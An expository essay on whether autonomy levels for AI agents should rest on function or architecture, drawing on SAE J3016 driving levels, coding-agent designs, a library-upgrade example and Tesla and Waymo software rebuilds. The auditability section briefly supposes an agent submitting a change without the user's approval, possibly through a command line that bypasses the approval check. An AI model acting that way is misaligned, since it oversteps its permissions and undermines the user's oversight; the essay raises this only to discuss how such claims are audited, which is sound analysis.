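# Classifying AI Agent Autonomy by Function or by Architecture

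## What it means to classify an agent by function or by architecture

An autonomy level describes how far a system acts without human involvement. The most familiar autonomy levels are for driving, where the standard SAE J3016 grades automation features by which parts of driving the system performs and which remain with a person. Several research groups have now written levels for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. These levels can depend on an agent's function, meaning what it does and what it leaves to people, or on its architecture, meaning what it consists of, such as whether one component writes a plan and a separate component carries it out. Should an autonomy level for agents depend on function or on architecture?

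The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's is "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition is functional because it mentions only the result for the user, while Anthropic's is architectural because it places control in a particular component, the model. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches, defining an agent as a system whose core decision module is an LLM that plans, calls tools, acts on an outside environment and adapts to what it observes.

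A language model alone only produces text. To act, it writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding program executes the request, and the result can go into the model's next prompt (Weber, 2026, *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*). This program, the orchestration code, is ordinary software that passes the model its inputs, runs its tool calls and determines when it stops. Engineers also call it a scaffold or a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Two agents can use the same model and differ in everything around it, so an agent's architecture depends largely on the orchestration code.

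Graded levels of automation go back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Such levels are used to attach consequences to each grade. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build in-house, a higher autonomy level calls for stricter governance controls. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose that a third-party body issue certificates so that other developers know how an agent behaves. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they distinguish it from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) similarly treats J3016 as grading which decisions the machine makes, not how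 intelligent it is.

A functional definition identifies something by what it does and which tasks it takes over, regardless of what it is made of. For example, "an agent that completes the task but asks a person to approve risky steps" is a functional description. Lawyers call a rule technology-neutral when it applies in the same way to every technique that performs the function. An architectural classification depends on a system's components and how they connect, as in "an agent with a separate planner."

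Published scales sometimes mix functional and architectural criteria. *Data Agents* (2026) models its six levels of agents that work with data on J3016 and distinguishes them by whether the human or the agent is in charge. But it also describes Level 1 agents as working in a "stateless" prompt-and-response framework, which is a property of the software. An agent that kept a memory between prompts but left just as much to its user as any other Level 1 agent would fit that level's human role but not its structural description. The scale would need another rule to place it.

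### Three meanings of "planning"

A good deal of the trouble comes from the word "planning", which can refer to a job, a software component or a responsibility.

As a function, planning means working out which steps will reach a goal, and in what order. Shahriar and colleagues divide an agent's working cycle into eight stages, with planning between reasoning and choosing an action. Simple tool-calling agents skip this stage, so when a task is long enough to need planning, the user may have to do it.

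A planner is a component, typically a model with its own instructions, that produces a plan for other components to carry out. An agent can plan without having a planner. Pi, one of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied, has no planner, and its developers document this as a deliberate choice. Pi's loop runs until the model stops calling tools, and any planning it does takes place in the model's ordinary replies.

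Autonomy levels can also depend on whether the user, the agent or both do the planning. The levels that Feng and colleagues propose vary this while holding the model, the tools, the environment and the user's request fixed. At the lowest level, the user does the long-term planning, even if the agent could have produced a plan. At the second, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. At the third, the agent writes the plan and revises it in response to the user's comments. None of these descriptions requires a planner component, so a scale can specify who does the planning without referring to architecture.

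Product features can blur the distinction between function and architecture. All four agents from model providers in the *Harness Engineering* study (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe) have a "plan mode". In Mistral Vibe's version, the agent can write only to a plan file until the user has reviewed the plan. The same loop runs plan mode and the agent's other profiles, and only the checks around the loop change, although the feature looks from the outside like a planner followed by an executor. Someone who recorded a separate planner based on the menu entry would be wrong about the components, but right that the user gets to review the plan.

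### Three agent designs

In the single-loop design, one model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The technical literature calls this a reason-and-act or ReAct loop. Mini-SWE-agent, a research agent of roughly 100 lines, shows how little it takes:

1. The program puts its standing instructions and the user's task into a list of messages.
2. It checks that the agent is still within its step and cost limits, then sends the list to the model.
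3. It runs the commands in the model's reply and adds their output to the list.
4. It sends the longer list back to the model, and continues until the model signals that it has finished or a limit runs out.

In the planner–executor design, one component, the planner, breaks a goal into subtasks, and other components, the executors, carry them out. In Weber's definition, the executors also return feedback, and the planner revises the plan and delegates again until it has the desired result. Aider, an open-source coding agent, has an optional "architect" mode with a similar design. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a source-code study of 13 coding agents, reports that a separate editor model in this mode receives the plan and generates the edits.

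In the orchestrator design, a lead model creates and directs other agents while the task is running. It splits up the task, writes a prompt for each worker, starts the workers (often in parallel), reads their reports and decides what to delegate next. For example, in the coordinator mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the lead sends workers to do research, combines their findings, and then moves on to implementation and verification. An orchestrator creates its workers as it needs them, unlike the planner in a planner–executor design, which hands its steps to a component that the developers have already built.

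The boundary between orchestrator–worker and planner–executor designs is blurry in practice, and authors draw it differently. Anthropic's engineers describe the company's Research feature as an orchestrator with workers. Weber, relying on their account, places it closer to planner–executor, apparently because the lead agent revises its strategy after seeing results. That label is also inexact, because the subagents search and adjust their own queries more independently than classical executors do.

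How common each design is depends on the sample. Shahriar and colleagues sorted 257 papers on agent security by architecture and found that 40.1% used a monolithic design, their term for one agent that plans and acts within a single loop, while 32.3% used a planner–executor design and 21.0% used a hybrid. They did not count orchestrators as a separate class.

The single loop is far more common among working coding agents than those figures suggest. All eleven agents in the study by Barbaste and colleagues use some variation of it, and the coordinator arrangements in Claude Code and Codex are layered on top of it. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compares a small research prototype, Ark, with the much larger Codex CLI and OpenCode, and reports the same control architecture in all three.

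Agents also combine these designs. Of the 13 agents that Rombaut examined, seven use a sequential ReAct loop as their main control structure, five can start sub-agents, and 11 build on more than one basic pattern, for example by adding a test-and-repair cycle. Rombaut concludes that these architectures are hard to sort into discrete types. This makes it difficult to assign levels by type, since most real agents would fit more than one.

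### The library-upgrade agent

The schemes are easier to compare when applied to the same example, here a library-upgrade agent. Most programs depend on libraries, which are packages of reusable code that other people maintain and occasionally update. A new version often breaks something in the programs that use it. The agent moves a repository (a program's files and their history) to the new version of one library. It installs the new version, runs the program's tests, repairs the code where tests fail, and submits the change.

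In the single-loop design, one model does all of this. It installs the library, reads the first failing test, edits a file and runs the tests again, deciding the order of the repairs as it goes. In the planner–executor design, a planner first looks through the code and writes a list of steps: install the library, rename these functions, rerun the tests, submit. An executor works down the list and reports what went wrong, and the planner revises the remaining steps. In the orchestrator design, a lead model runs the tests, finds failures in, say, four parts of the program, starts a repair agent for each, gathers their edits and submits the result. All three designs use the same language model and tools, and have the same goal of an upgraded repository.

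Each of the three designs comes in two user settings, making six versions. Under "approval", the user must sign off on consequential actions, which here are installing the new third-party code and submitting the change. Under "observer", the user can only read the logs and stop the agent.

Real agents let users switch between comparable settings. Gemini CLI has one mode that asks the user about each tool call and another, named YOLO, that approves everything automatically. The design does, however, affect where an agent can ask for approval. In Claude Code, as Barbaste and colleagues describe it, a sub-agent running in the background cannot ask the user for permission. The orchestration code treats the request as refused, and unresolved cases go to the coordinator. An orchestrator version of the library-upgrade agent might likewise need to route its approvals through the lead model, which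 the single-loop version does not need to do.

A functional scale groups the six versions by user setting, so the three approval versions share one level and the three observer versions share another. An architecture-anchored scale groups them by design. It puts a single-loop agent that must ask before submitting at the same level as a single-loop agent that never asks, unless the scale counts the approval check as a component.

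As a compromise for systems with one design nested inside another, Weber suggests classifying the system at the level the user deals with and recording the nesting as a property of the inner parts. For example, in one assistant for choosing manufacturing equipment, the user deals with a router that passes requests to specialists, one of which is itself a chain of model calls. Weber's rule would classify the assistant by its router. The label is still architectural, but changes deep inside the system no longer affect it.

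Three designs can do the same job, which is an example of what philosophers call multiple realisability. Hilary Putnam made the classic case for it in "Psychological Predicates" (1967), where he argued against the view that pain is a particular state of the brain. An octopus and a mammal can both be in pain although their nervous systems differ greatly, so Putnam identified pain with a functional state, one defined by its role in the whole organism. Software has plainer examples. In Moatless Tools, one of the agents that Rombaut studied, the same component chooses and performs each step whether the program calls it in a simple loop or uses it to explore a branching tree of attempts, and a configuration setting determines which. But Rombaut points out that architectures differ in cost, reliability and the ways they fail, even when general descriptions of their abilities are identical.

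### Auditability and robustness

We test every scheme for auditability and robustness. Auditability is how well an outsider can check a claimed classification against evidence. Robustness is how well a classification keeps its meaning and stays correct when developers redesign the systems it covers.

Architectural claims can be easy to check when the code is public. Rombaut ties each classification to a file and line number in a fixed version of the program, so anyone can look it up. Claims about closed products are much harder to check. Rombaut left out Claude Code because Anthropic had published no source repository for it, while Barbaste and colleagues worked from a snapshot of its source that was in circulation. For several commercial systems, Weber relied on the vendors' own descriptions, some of which did not state the architecture. Even with full access to the code, a reader can determine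 less about an agent than about a conventional program. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) argues that when a model's learned behaviour partly determines what happens next, observing the running system matters as much as inspecting its code.

An auditor with no access to the code could still test the claim that the library-upgrade agent needs the user's approval to submit a change. The auditor requests an upgrade, withholds approval and sees whether the agent submits the change anyway. If it does, the claim is false, but if it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the agent might have another way to submit the change, such as a general command line that bypasses the approval check.

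Suppose the developers replace the agent's single loop with a planner and an executor but keep the same approval rule. If the level is meant to state how far the agent acts without human involvement, a robust definition should give the same level as before. The level is wrong if it changes when the user's role has not, or if it stays the same when the user's role has changed. A definition can also stop applying, for example when a scale is based on what the planner may do and a new version of the agent has no planner.

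Such redesigns are frequent. Barbaste and colleagues examined eight of their eleven agents in April 2026 and again in July, and had to substantively revise three of their earlier general observations. One of those agents, OpenHands, had a mechanism that delegated to one sub-agent at a time. By July it had dropped that mechanism and could run several sub-agents at once. An autonomy level that depended on this detail would have needed revising within the year, even if nothing had changed for the people using OpenHands.

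## How SAE J3016 defines driving levels without describing the system

SAE J3016 is the standard behind phrases such as "a Level 4 car". SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, first issued it in January 2014. An SAE committee wrote the current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). None of the standard's level definitions describes how the system works inside.

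The April 2021 edition of SAE J3016 is still the latest. The British standards catalogue lists the version under ISO's number, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the project entry from DIN, the German standards institute, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. The successor's planned document number marks it as a committee draft.

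### The work of driving

The committee begins with the job and only then turns to who does it. What it calls the dynamic driving task (DDT) is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, and it includes six subtasks:

1. Steering, which controls the vehicle's sideways motion.
2. Accelerating and braking, which control its motion along the road.
3. Monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response.
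4. Carrying out that response.
5. Planning manoeuvres.
6. Making the vehicle noticeable to others, for example with lights, the horn or signals.

Monitoring and responding matter so much to the levels that the committee gives them a joint name, object and event detection and response (OEDR).

The limits of the dynamic driving task (DDT) come from a 1985 review of driver behaviour models by J. A. Michon, which divides driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort. Strategic effort is planning the trip, including whether to go, when, where and by which route. Tactical effort is manoeuvring during the trip, such as deciding to overtake or choosing a speed. Operational effort is making split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration. The DDT covers tactical and operational effort but not strategic effort.

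Choosing its own route therefore does not raise a car's level. SAE International treats the route as the user's decision even when navigation software works it out, and even when a robotaxi company automates the timing, routes and destinations of a whole fleet. Planning a lane change, however, is part of the DDT. Anyone defining levels for agents also has to decide where the task begins. For the library-upgrade agent, it would be natural to leave out the decision to upgrade the library.

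A feature must also perform its part of the DDT on a sustained basis, meaning both during and between external events. Automatic emergency braking intervenes only for a moment, so it does not count as driving automation. Conventional cruise control holds a set speed but does not respond to other vehicles, so a car using it is at Level 0. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front, is Level 1.

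### Who does what at each level

SAE J3016 also defines the operational design domain, which is the conditions the manufacturer designed a feature to work in, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. The fallback is the response when the system fails or is about to leave that domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The following table condenses SAE International's summary of the levels.

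| Level | Steering and speed | OEDR | Fallback | Domain | Person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Driver |
| 1, Driver Assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person | Limited | Fallback-ready user |
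| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited | Passenger |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | Passenger |

At Levels 1 and 2, the system can recognise and respond to some events, but the driver has to supervise it and deal with the rest. In SAE International's interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), committee chair Barbara Wendling used General Motors' Super Cruise as an example. It steers and controls speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but it is a Level 2 feature because the driver must keep watching the road in case something falls off the truck ahead.

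At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must stay receptive to a request to take over. SAE J3016 compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which people notice without having monitored it beforehand. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody has to be receptive, so anyone on board is a passenger while the system is engaged.

The person can be outside the car. Wendling described a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked one, which it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. The vehicle is Level 3 if someone in an operations centre steers it past with a joystick, which is remote driving, and Level 4 if that person sends an instruction and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre, which is remote assistance. The sensors and most of the software could be the same in both cases.

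### Assigning a level to a traffic-jam feature

SAE International sorts features by five criteria, which work as a series of questions:

1. Does the feature handle steering or speed on a sustained basis? If it handles neither, it is Level 0.
2. Does it handle both at the same time? If it handles only one, it is Level 1.
3. Does it also perform the whole of OEDR? If not, it is Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback? If not, it is Level 3.
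5. Does it work only within a limited domain? If so, it is Level 4, and otherwise Level 5.

A feature that drives the car in dense, slow freeway traffic is at least Level 3 because it steers, controls speed, and detects and responds to everything it needs to. When the traffic clears, the car is about to leave the feature's domain.

If the manufacturer relies on a person to take over at this point, the feature is Level 3. The feature issues a "request to intervene", keeps driving for at least several seconds, and hands over control. If the system can always reach a safe stop itself, the feature is Level 4. It may still alert the person that it is time to drive, but it will stop the car safely even if the person is asleep and doesn't respond. The feature cannot be Level 5, because it works only in traffic jams.

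A system that can usually stop safely is still Level 3, not Level 4, if it needs a person in even some of the situations in its domain. It may pull onto the shoulder when there is one, but Wendling's counterexample is a failure on a bridge that has no shoulder. The fourth question is therefore about what the manufacturer can promise, which typical behaviour does not show. Two cars could behave identically on every recorded trip and still differ in level because only one manufacturer had provided for the bridge.

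A person may not respond to a request to take over driving. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a review of criticisms of J3016, note that researchers have gone back to Sheridan's ten-level scale partly because Level 3 deals poorly with the driver's actual authority and involvement. To see why an unanswered request is a problem, let *p* be the probability that the person does not respond, *a* the value of a successful takeover, *b* the value of an automatic stop, and *c* the harm of having nobody drive the car. A system that switches itself off after a fixed time has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*a* − *pc*. A system that keeps driving until the person takes over, and stops the car if that never happens, has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*. If people are equally likely to respond to both, the second system is better by *p*(*b* + *c*), which is positive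 whenever the person might not respond.

The 2021 text of J3016 permits the persistent design but does not require it. A system with that design is Level 4 if it can reach a minimal risk condition whenever necessary, since a Level 4 system may prompt a person to drive before it stops by itself. A Level 3 car may instead have a "failure mitigation strategy" that stops it in its lane with the hazard lamps on when the person ignores a request to drive. The committee counts this strategy as a function of the vehicle, not of the automated driving system, so it does not raise the level.

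Level 3 and Level 4 differ here in whether the manufacturer made a person responsible for the fallback, which is hard to observe. A stop in the current lane can also qualify as a minimal risk condition at Level 4, so someone who saw a car stop in its lane after an unanswered alert could not tell which level the feature was. Inspecting the car's hardware and software might not help, because the committee accepts that the automated driving system and the rest of the vehicle may share processors and code.

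### How the committee left architecture out

J3016 lists "Provide functional definitions" as one of its six guiding principles, and its definitions follow it closely. It defines an automated driving system, its term for any system at Levels 3 to 5, as the hardware and software that are "collectively capable" of performing the entire dynamic driving task (DDT). The word "collectively" does not specify how many components there are or how they divide the work.

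The committee also avoids the words "autonomous" and "control". It rejects "autonomous" partly because the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside sources for functions such as data acquisition. SAE International would call a vehicle with that dependence "cooperative", but none of the five criteria concerns it, so an independent system and a cooperative one can have the same level. The committee discourages "control" because its legal and popular meanings have little to do with engineering control loops, and it prefers to say who performs the DDT.

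SAE J3016 assigns levels to features rather than to vehicles. In one of the standard's examples, a single driving automation system offers Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and the four features share much of their hardware and software. Because one architecture can support all four levels, a level cannot be a property of the architecture.

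Very different systems can share a level. Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, two social researchers writing in Technology and Society, point out that people apply the label "Level Four" both to Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and to slow shuttles on dedicated infrastructure at Heathrow Airport. They consider this a defect because the two have little in common. The SAE committee responds that an accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 must include its operational design domain as well as its level, a combination it calls a usage specification. Stayton and Stilgoe observe that in everyday use people often state the level without the domain.

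SAE International covers architecture in a separate document, *Definitions for Terms Related to Automated Driving Systems Reference Architecture* (2022), known as J3131. It describes the software components of a typical automated driving system and the relationships between them, mainly for Levels 4 and 5, though it too defines the components by the functions they perform. It imposes no requirements. Wendling compared J3016 to a constitution, with J3131 and other documents supplying more specific definitions that are consistent with it. Under this arrangement, engineers can revise the reference architecture without changing the levels, and a manufacturer can depart from it without changing its system's level.

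One passage in J3016 seems to describe a system's architecture. It accompanies a diagram of driving as nested loops. Level 1 automates part of the innermost loop, Level 2 automates all of it, and Levels 3 to 5 automate both inner loops. Engineers often build machines with a fast controller inside a slower one, so a reader could conclude that a Level 3 car must contain two such controllers.

The loops in SAE J3016's diagram represent driving functions rather than parts of a system. The caption calls the diagram a "Schematic (not a control diagram) view of driving task". Wherever the text names a loop, it lists the loop's functions in brackets: steering, speed, and limited or complete object and event detection and response (OEDR). The loops also exist without automation, when a human driver performs all the functions. A single neural network that performed all of these functions would automate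 both inner loops without containing either as a separate part.

Using the loops does commit the committee to one way of dividing up driving, which it took from research on human drivers. The difference between Levels 1 and 2 makes sense only because steering and speed are separate things to control. Every driver knows this, and it is true of any car, whatever its software. Agent tasks such as upgrading a library have no comparable list of universally accepted subtasks, so anyone proposing an agent scale would have to argue for their own.

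The history of J3016 is some evidence that functional levels are robust. Stayton and Stilgoe report that the document tripled in length over its 2016 and 2018 revisions while the levels' overall structure hardly changed. A ten-year retrospective by Eley, King and colleagues, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), describes how the document grew from technical terminology to cover human roles, and later fleet operations and remote assistance. In 2021, for instance, new jobs for people prompted the committee to change its definition of a vehicle built for driverless operation. The definition had been limited to Levels 4 and 5, and the change allowed a Level 3 version with a remote person as the fallback. Still, the numbering has survived partly because laws and marketing already use it, which makes it hard to replace.

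### The manufacturer's intent decides the level

The committee also gave up a way of checking a feature's level when it left the system's internals out of the definitions. Section 8.2 of J3016 states that levels are assigned rather than measured. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it knows from designing, developing and testing the feature, and the level expresses the manufacturer's design intent. SAE International adds that no complete set of tests can conclusively identify or verify a feature's level.

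For example, the manufacturer of the Level 4 traffic-jam feature claims that the system will reach a safe stop after every relevant failure, anywhere in its domain. An outsider can test it with a blocked camera, a burst tyre and a missing shoulder, but cannot test every combination of failures and road conditions. A thousand successful trials would make the claim more believable but would not prove that the system will stop safely in the next one.

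A failed trial does not refute the claim either. A Level 5 feature does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it cannot handle. Someone who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the fallback-ready user, because the design and the instructions assign that role whether or not the person fulfils it. The same reasoning would weaken the withheld-approval test of the library-upgrade agent. If the agent submitted the change without approval, the developers could answer that they had designed it to ask and that this run was a malfunction. The auditor would have found a serious fault without showing that the level was wrong.

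In some cases the level even depends on the manufacturer's reasons for a restriction. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere a typical human driver reasonably could. Yet the committee allows a car that will not drive outside the United States to be Level 5, as long as the restriction comes from foreign law or business considerations and not from the technology. An observer on the roadside could not distinguish a car that stops at the Canadian border for legal reasons from one that stops because it cannot read Canadian road signs.

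An auditor can still find some evidence of a feature's level without access to the code. The committee gives the example of a feature that falls short of Level 4 because it occasionally relies on a remote person for the fallback, an arrangement that staffing records or an operations manual could reveal. The committee also expects manufacturers to explain a feature's capabilities and limits to users, for example in the owner's manual. Kim and colleagues examined manuals for Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPilot Assist, and found that they use the manufacturers' product names and omit the SAE levels. The instructions can still help identify the level, since a manual that requires the driver to watch the road at all times describes Level 2 at most.

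Wendling said that a company that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would face serious liability, and that its competitors would probably call it out. That might deter crude exaggeration, but it depends on someone outside the company noticing the difference, which section 8.2 makes difficult.

The disagreement is sharpest over prototypes. Companies often test Level 4 systems on public roads with a safety driver who is responsible for the vehicle. Stayton and Stilgoe argue that if safe operation depends on this driver, the vehicle can be no higher than Level 3 in practice, and that calling it Level 4 classifies it by a capability it may not achieve. Under the 2021 text, however, the level follows the design intended for production, so it would be incorrect to call such a feature Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it.

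Both positions are consistent, and they serve different purposes. An engineer needs a stable name for the product under development. A city official who wants to know what the person in the driver's seat must do now can't learn this from the name, and might be misled by it. Stayton and Stilgoe suggest that developers state the conditions of testing as well as of use, which would meet the official's need. This would also suit agents, whose developers may supervise a trial closely before letting the same software run with an observer.

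### What the numbers mean to readers

Section 8.3 describes the levels as nominal rather than ordinal, which would make them names and not ranks. SAE International explains that a higher number does not imply greater merit, more sophisticated technology or later deployment. Level 4 driverless shuttles have run on enclosed courses for decades, while a Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is technically far more demanding.

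Stayton and Stilgoe reply that people understand numbered categories differently. They argue that treating the levels as a ladder makes more automation look like progress and Level 5, which they regard as unattainable, look like the goal. It also leads people to expect higher levels to be more difficult. They report that researchers have described it as surprising that Level 3, with its awkward handover to a person, might be harder to engineer than Level 4.

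J3016 itself supports the critics' point. Each of the first four criteria adds to the system's share of the work, and the committee elsewhere writes of "a step-wise progression through the levels". The levels are therefore ordered by how much the system does and where it can do it. The defensible part of section 8.3 is that this order does not rank systems by quality or difficulty. An auditor can safely infer that a Level 4 feature leaves less of the driving to a person than a Level 2 feature does, but not which is the better product.

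The numbering also encourages suppliers to advertise in-between levels such as "Level 2+", usually for systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Kim and colleagues reproduce examples from ZF and Mobileye. Wendling replied that no such level exists. A person either has to keep watching the road or does not, and an in-between label would hide which is true. The committee is surely right about this, since the whole value of the Level 2 label is that it tells drivers they are still driving.

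Consumers, policymakers and even researchers have sometimes misunderstood the levels. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before the first car with a Level 3 system had entered the European market. In a letter to SAE, Auto Innovators (2022), an association of carmakers, complained that consumers and policymakers persistently confused Level 2 with Levels 3 to 5, especially over the responsibility of the person in the driver's seat. The complaint carries weight because carmakers assign the levels. Kim and colleagues themselves class lane keeping assistance as Level 1, whereas J3016 excludes it as a momentary intervention and classes lane centring, which steers continuously, as Level 1.

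Wendling told SAE International that J3016 is an engineering standard and "not really aimed at the general public", although SAE has published a simplified version for lay readers. She called it a convention that could have been different but is comprehensive and coherent, and said that without it critics would have no shared language for their arguments. Her defence is partly fair, but the committee's guiding principles include being useful in "law, media, and public discourse", so public misunderstanding counts against J3016 by the committee's own criteria. Wendling also admitted that the designers of its public chart never found a correct way to draw OEDR, the subtask that separates Level 2 from Level 3.

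Kim and colleagues' main structural objection is that a single scale merges a system's capabilities and operating conditions with the person's role. The committee concedes much of this, describing the division of roles and the operating conditions as independent dimensions that it collapsed into one set of levels for simplicity. As a result, Levels 4 and 5 differ only in operating conditions, while every lower step changes the division of roles.

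Another criticism in the same review is that the levels treat human control as all or nothing. In haptic shared control, the driver and the system turn the steering wheel together, and each can sense the other's force. J3016 assigns each subtask entirely to the driver or the system, so shared control doesn't fit any of its levels well. A similar problem arises when a user and an agent edit the same plan.

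J3016 has no obvious replacement. Kim and colleagues favour giving experts separate descriptions of capability, domain and human responsibility, and giving the public a few plainly named driving modes. They base this on desk research and one workshop with seven experts, all from Europe, and they acknowledge that a clearly better taxonomy would be difficult to produce. The alternatives they review include the three modes of the European safety programme Euro NCAP (assisted, automated and autonomous), a similar scheme from Germany's road research institute, and adaptations of Sheridan's scale. All of them classify cars by what the person must do or where the system can operate, not by the design of their software.

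## What happened to the driving levels when the software was rebuilt as neural networks

For most of J3016's history, engineers built driving software as a chain of separate modules. A perception module located the road and the objects on it, a planning module chose a path, and a control module turned the path into steering and braking. Developers have since moved much of this work into neural networks that they train end to end, so one training process adjusts everything between the sensor data and the chosen path. Japan's delegates to the UN working group on automated driving use the term more strictly. In an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, they describe an end-to-end system as a single AI model that performs the entire driving task, from perception to decision-making.

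Under either meaning, this redesign is much larger than replacing the library-upgrade agent's planner and executor with a single loop. If the J3016 levels are robust, they should have stayed the same wherever the person's role did.

### Tesla and Waymo before and after

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets and highways while the driver supervises. Version 12 reached customers in early 2024. According to Tesla's release notes, it replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for city driving with a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips. Neural networks did most of the perception in earlier versions, so version 12 mainly replaced the hand-written code that decided how the car should respond to what it perceived.

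The level stayed at 2. In late 2020, Tesla's lawyers told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the city-streets feature was Level 2 and that they expected the final release to be Level 2 too. Tesla also described the feature, then called FSD Beta, as Level 2 in its February 2023 recall. In October 2024, with version 12 on the road, the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA opened a defect investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas and also described FSD as partial driving automation, J3016's name for Level 2. The driver had to watch the road before and after the rebuild, and under J3016 that is enough to keep a feature at Level 2.

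For some months in 2024, the two architectures ran in the same car. Early releases of version 12 used the new network on city streets and the older software on highways, so a Tesla switched architectures when it entered a freeway. The driver's duties were the same on both roads. A scale based on architecture would have had to give the feature two classifications within one trip or pick one arbitrarily.

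Waymo's change was more gradual. In its 2017 safety report, the company described separate software for perception, predicting what other road users would do, and planning, and classed the system as Level 4. In December 2025 it described a "foundation model" in which one part combines data from the cameras, lidar and radar, another uses a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes, and a third predicts how the scene will develop and generates paths for the car. Waymo can train these parts together, but they still pass explicit descriptions of objects and roads to each other, and a separate layer on the car checks the paths the model generates. By Japan's definition this is probably not an end-to-end system, although Waymo trains it end to end.

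In October 2024, Waymo also presented EMMA, a model that fits Japan's definition better because it turns camera images directly into a planned path. But EMMA was a research model that could process only a few images at a time and did not use lidar or radar, so it doesn't show what software Waymo's robotaxis run. The robotaxis carried passengers with nobody in the driver's seat both before and after these publications, which is the Level 4 division of roles. Nothing in Waymo's accounts of its software suggests a different one.

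### Related software at different levels

Tesla also offers closely related software at two levels. In June 2025 it opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with Model Y cars that its chief executive, Elon Musk, described as unmodified and straight from the factory. Musk said the cars ran a newer version of the software that would soon merge with the customers' version. NHTSA collects crash reports in two categories, one for Level 2 features and one for automated driving systems at Levels 3 to 5. Tesla reported crashes of customers' cars using FSD in the Level 2 category and crashes of its Austin robotaxis in the other. The two products differed in who was responsible for watching the road, which is enough to put them on different sides of J3016's line between Levels 2 and 3. The evidence for how similar their software was is mostly Musk's word.

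The reverse case, in which differently built systems share a level, is easier to document. General Motors' Super Cruise, another Level 2 feature, relies on detailed maps that the company made in advance with lidar, and it works only on the roads it has mapped. FSD has no such restriction and drives mainly from camera images. Versions 11 and 12 of FSD are a second example. The driver supervises all of these systems, so the shared level is correct, but a driver who knew only the level could not tell that Super Cruise will not operate on an unmapped road and FSD will. This is why J3016 calls for the operational design domain to be stated along with the level.

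The domain does not cover everything that the rebuild changed. When a modular system hits a pedestrian, engineers can check the record of what passed between the modules. If the perception module reported a pedestrian and the planner drove on, the fault is in the planner. A single network may have no such record. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's paper raises concerns that it is hard to see how end-to-end systems reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour, or find the root cause of an accident. The same paper says these systems respond more flexibly to traffic and cost less, since they depend less on high-definition maps. None of these differences affects the level. Waymo uses explicit object descriptions and a separate checking layer to try to keep some of the visibility that is lost with a single network.

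In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether FSD could detect and respond properly to reduced visibility, after crashes in which the system was in use in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The crashes did not show that the Level 2 classification was wrong, because at that level the driver has to deal with whatever the system misses. But no one could have predicted from the level that glare would be the problem, and the choice of sensors was much more informative about that.

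If a company tests a modular system over millions of kilometres and then replaces it with a neural network, the level stays the same because the driver's role has not changed. However, the test results do not automatically apply to the network, since they describe how different software behaved. A buyer who sees the same level on both versions might reasonably assume that the old safety record applies to the new one. Similarly, an upgrade to an agent could keep the user's approval rule but discard the code that the developers had spent a year testing.

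### Disputes over Tesla's level and product names

J3016 assigns levels by the manufacturer's design intent, which Tesla described inconsistently. Its lawyers told the DMV that the city-streets feature was a Level 2 product and would remain one, while the company advertised to customers a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

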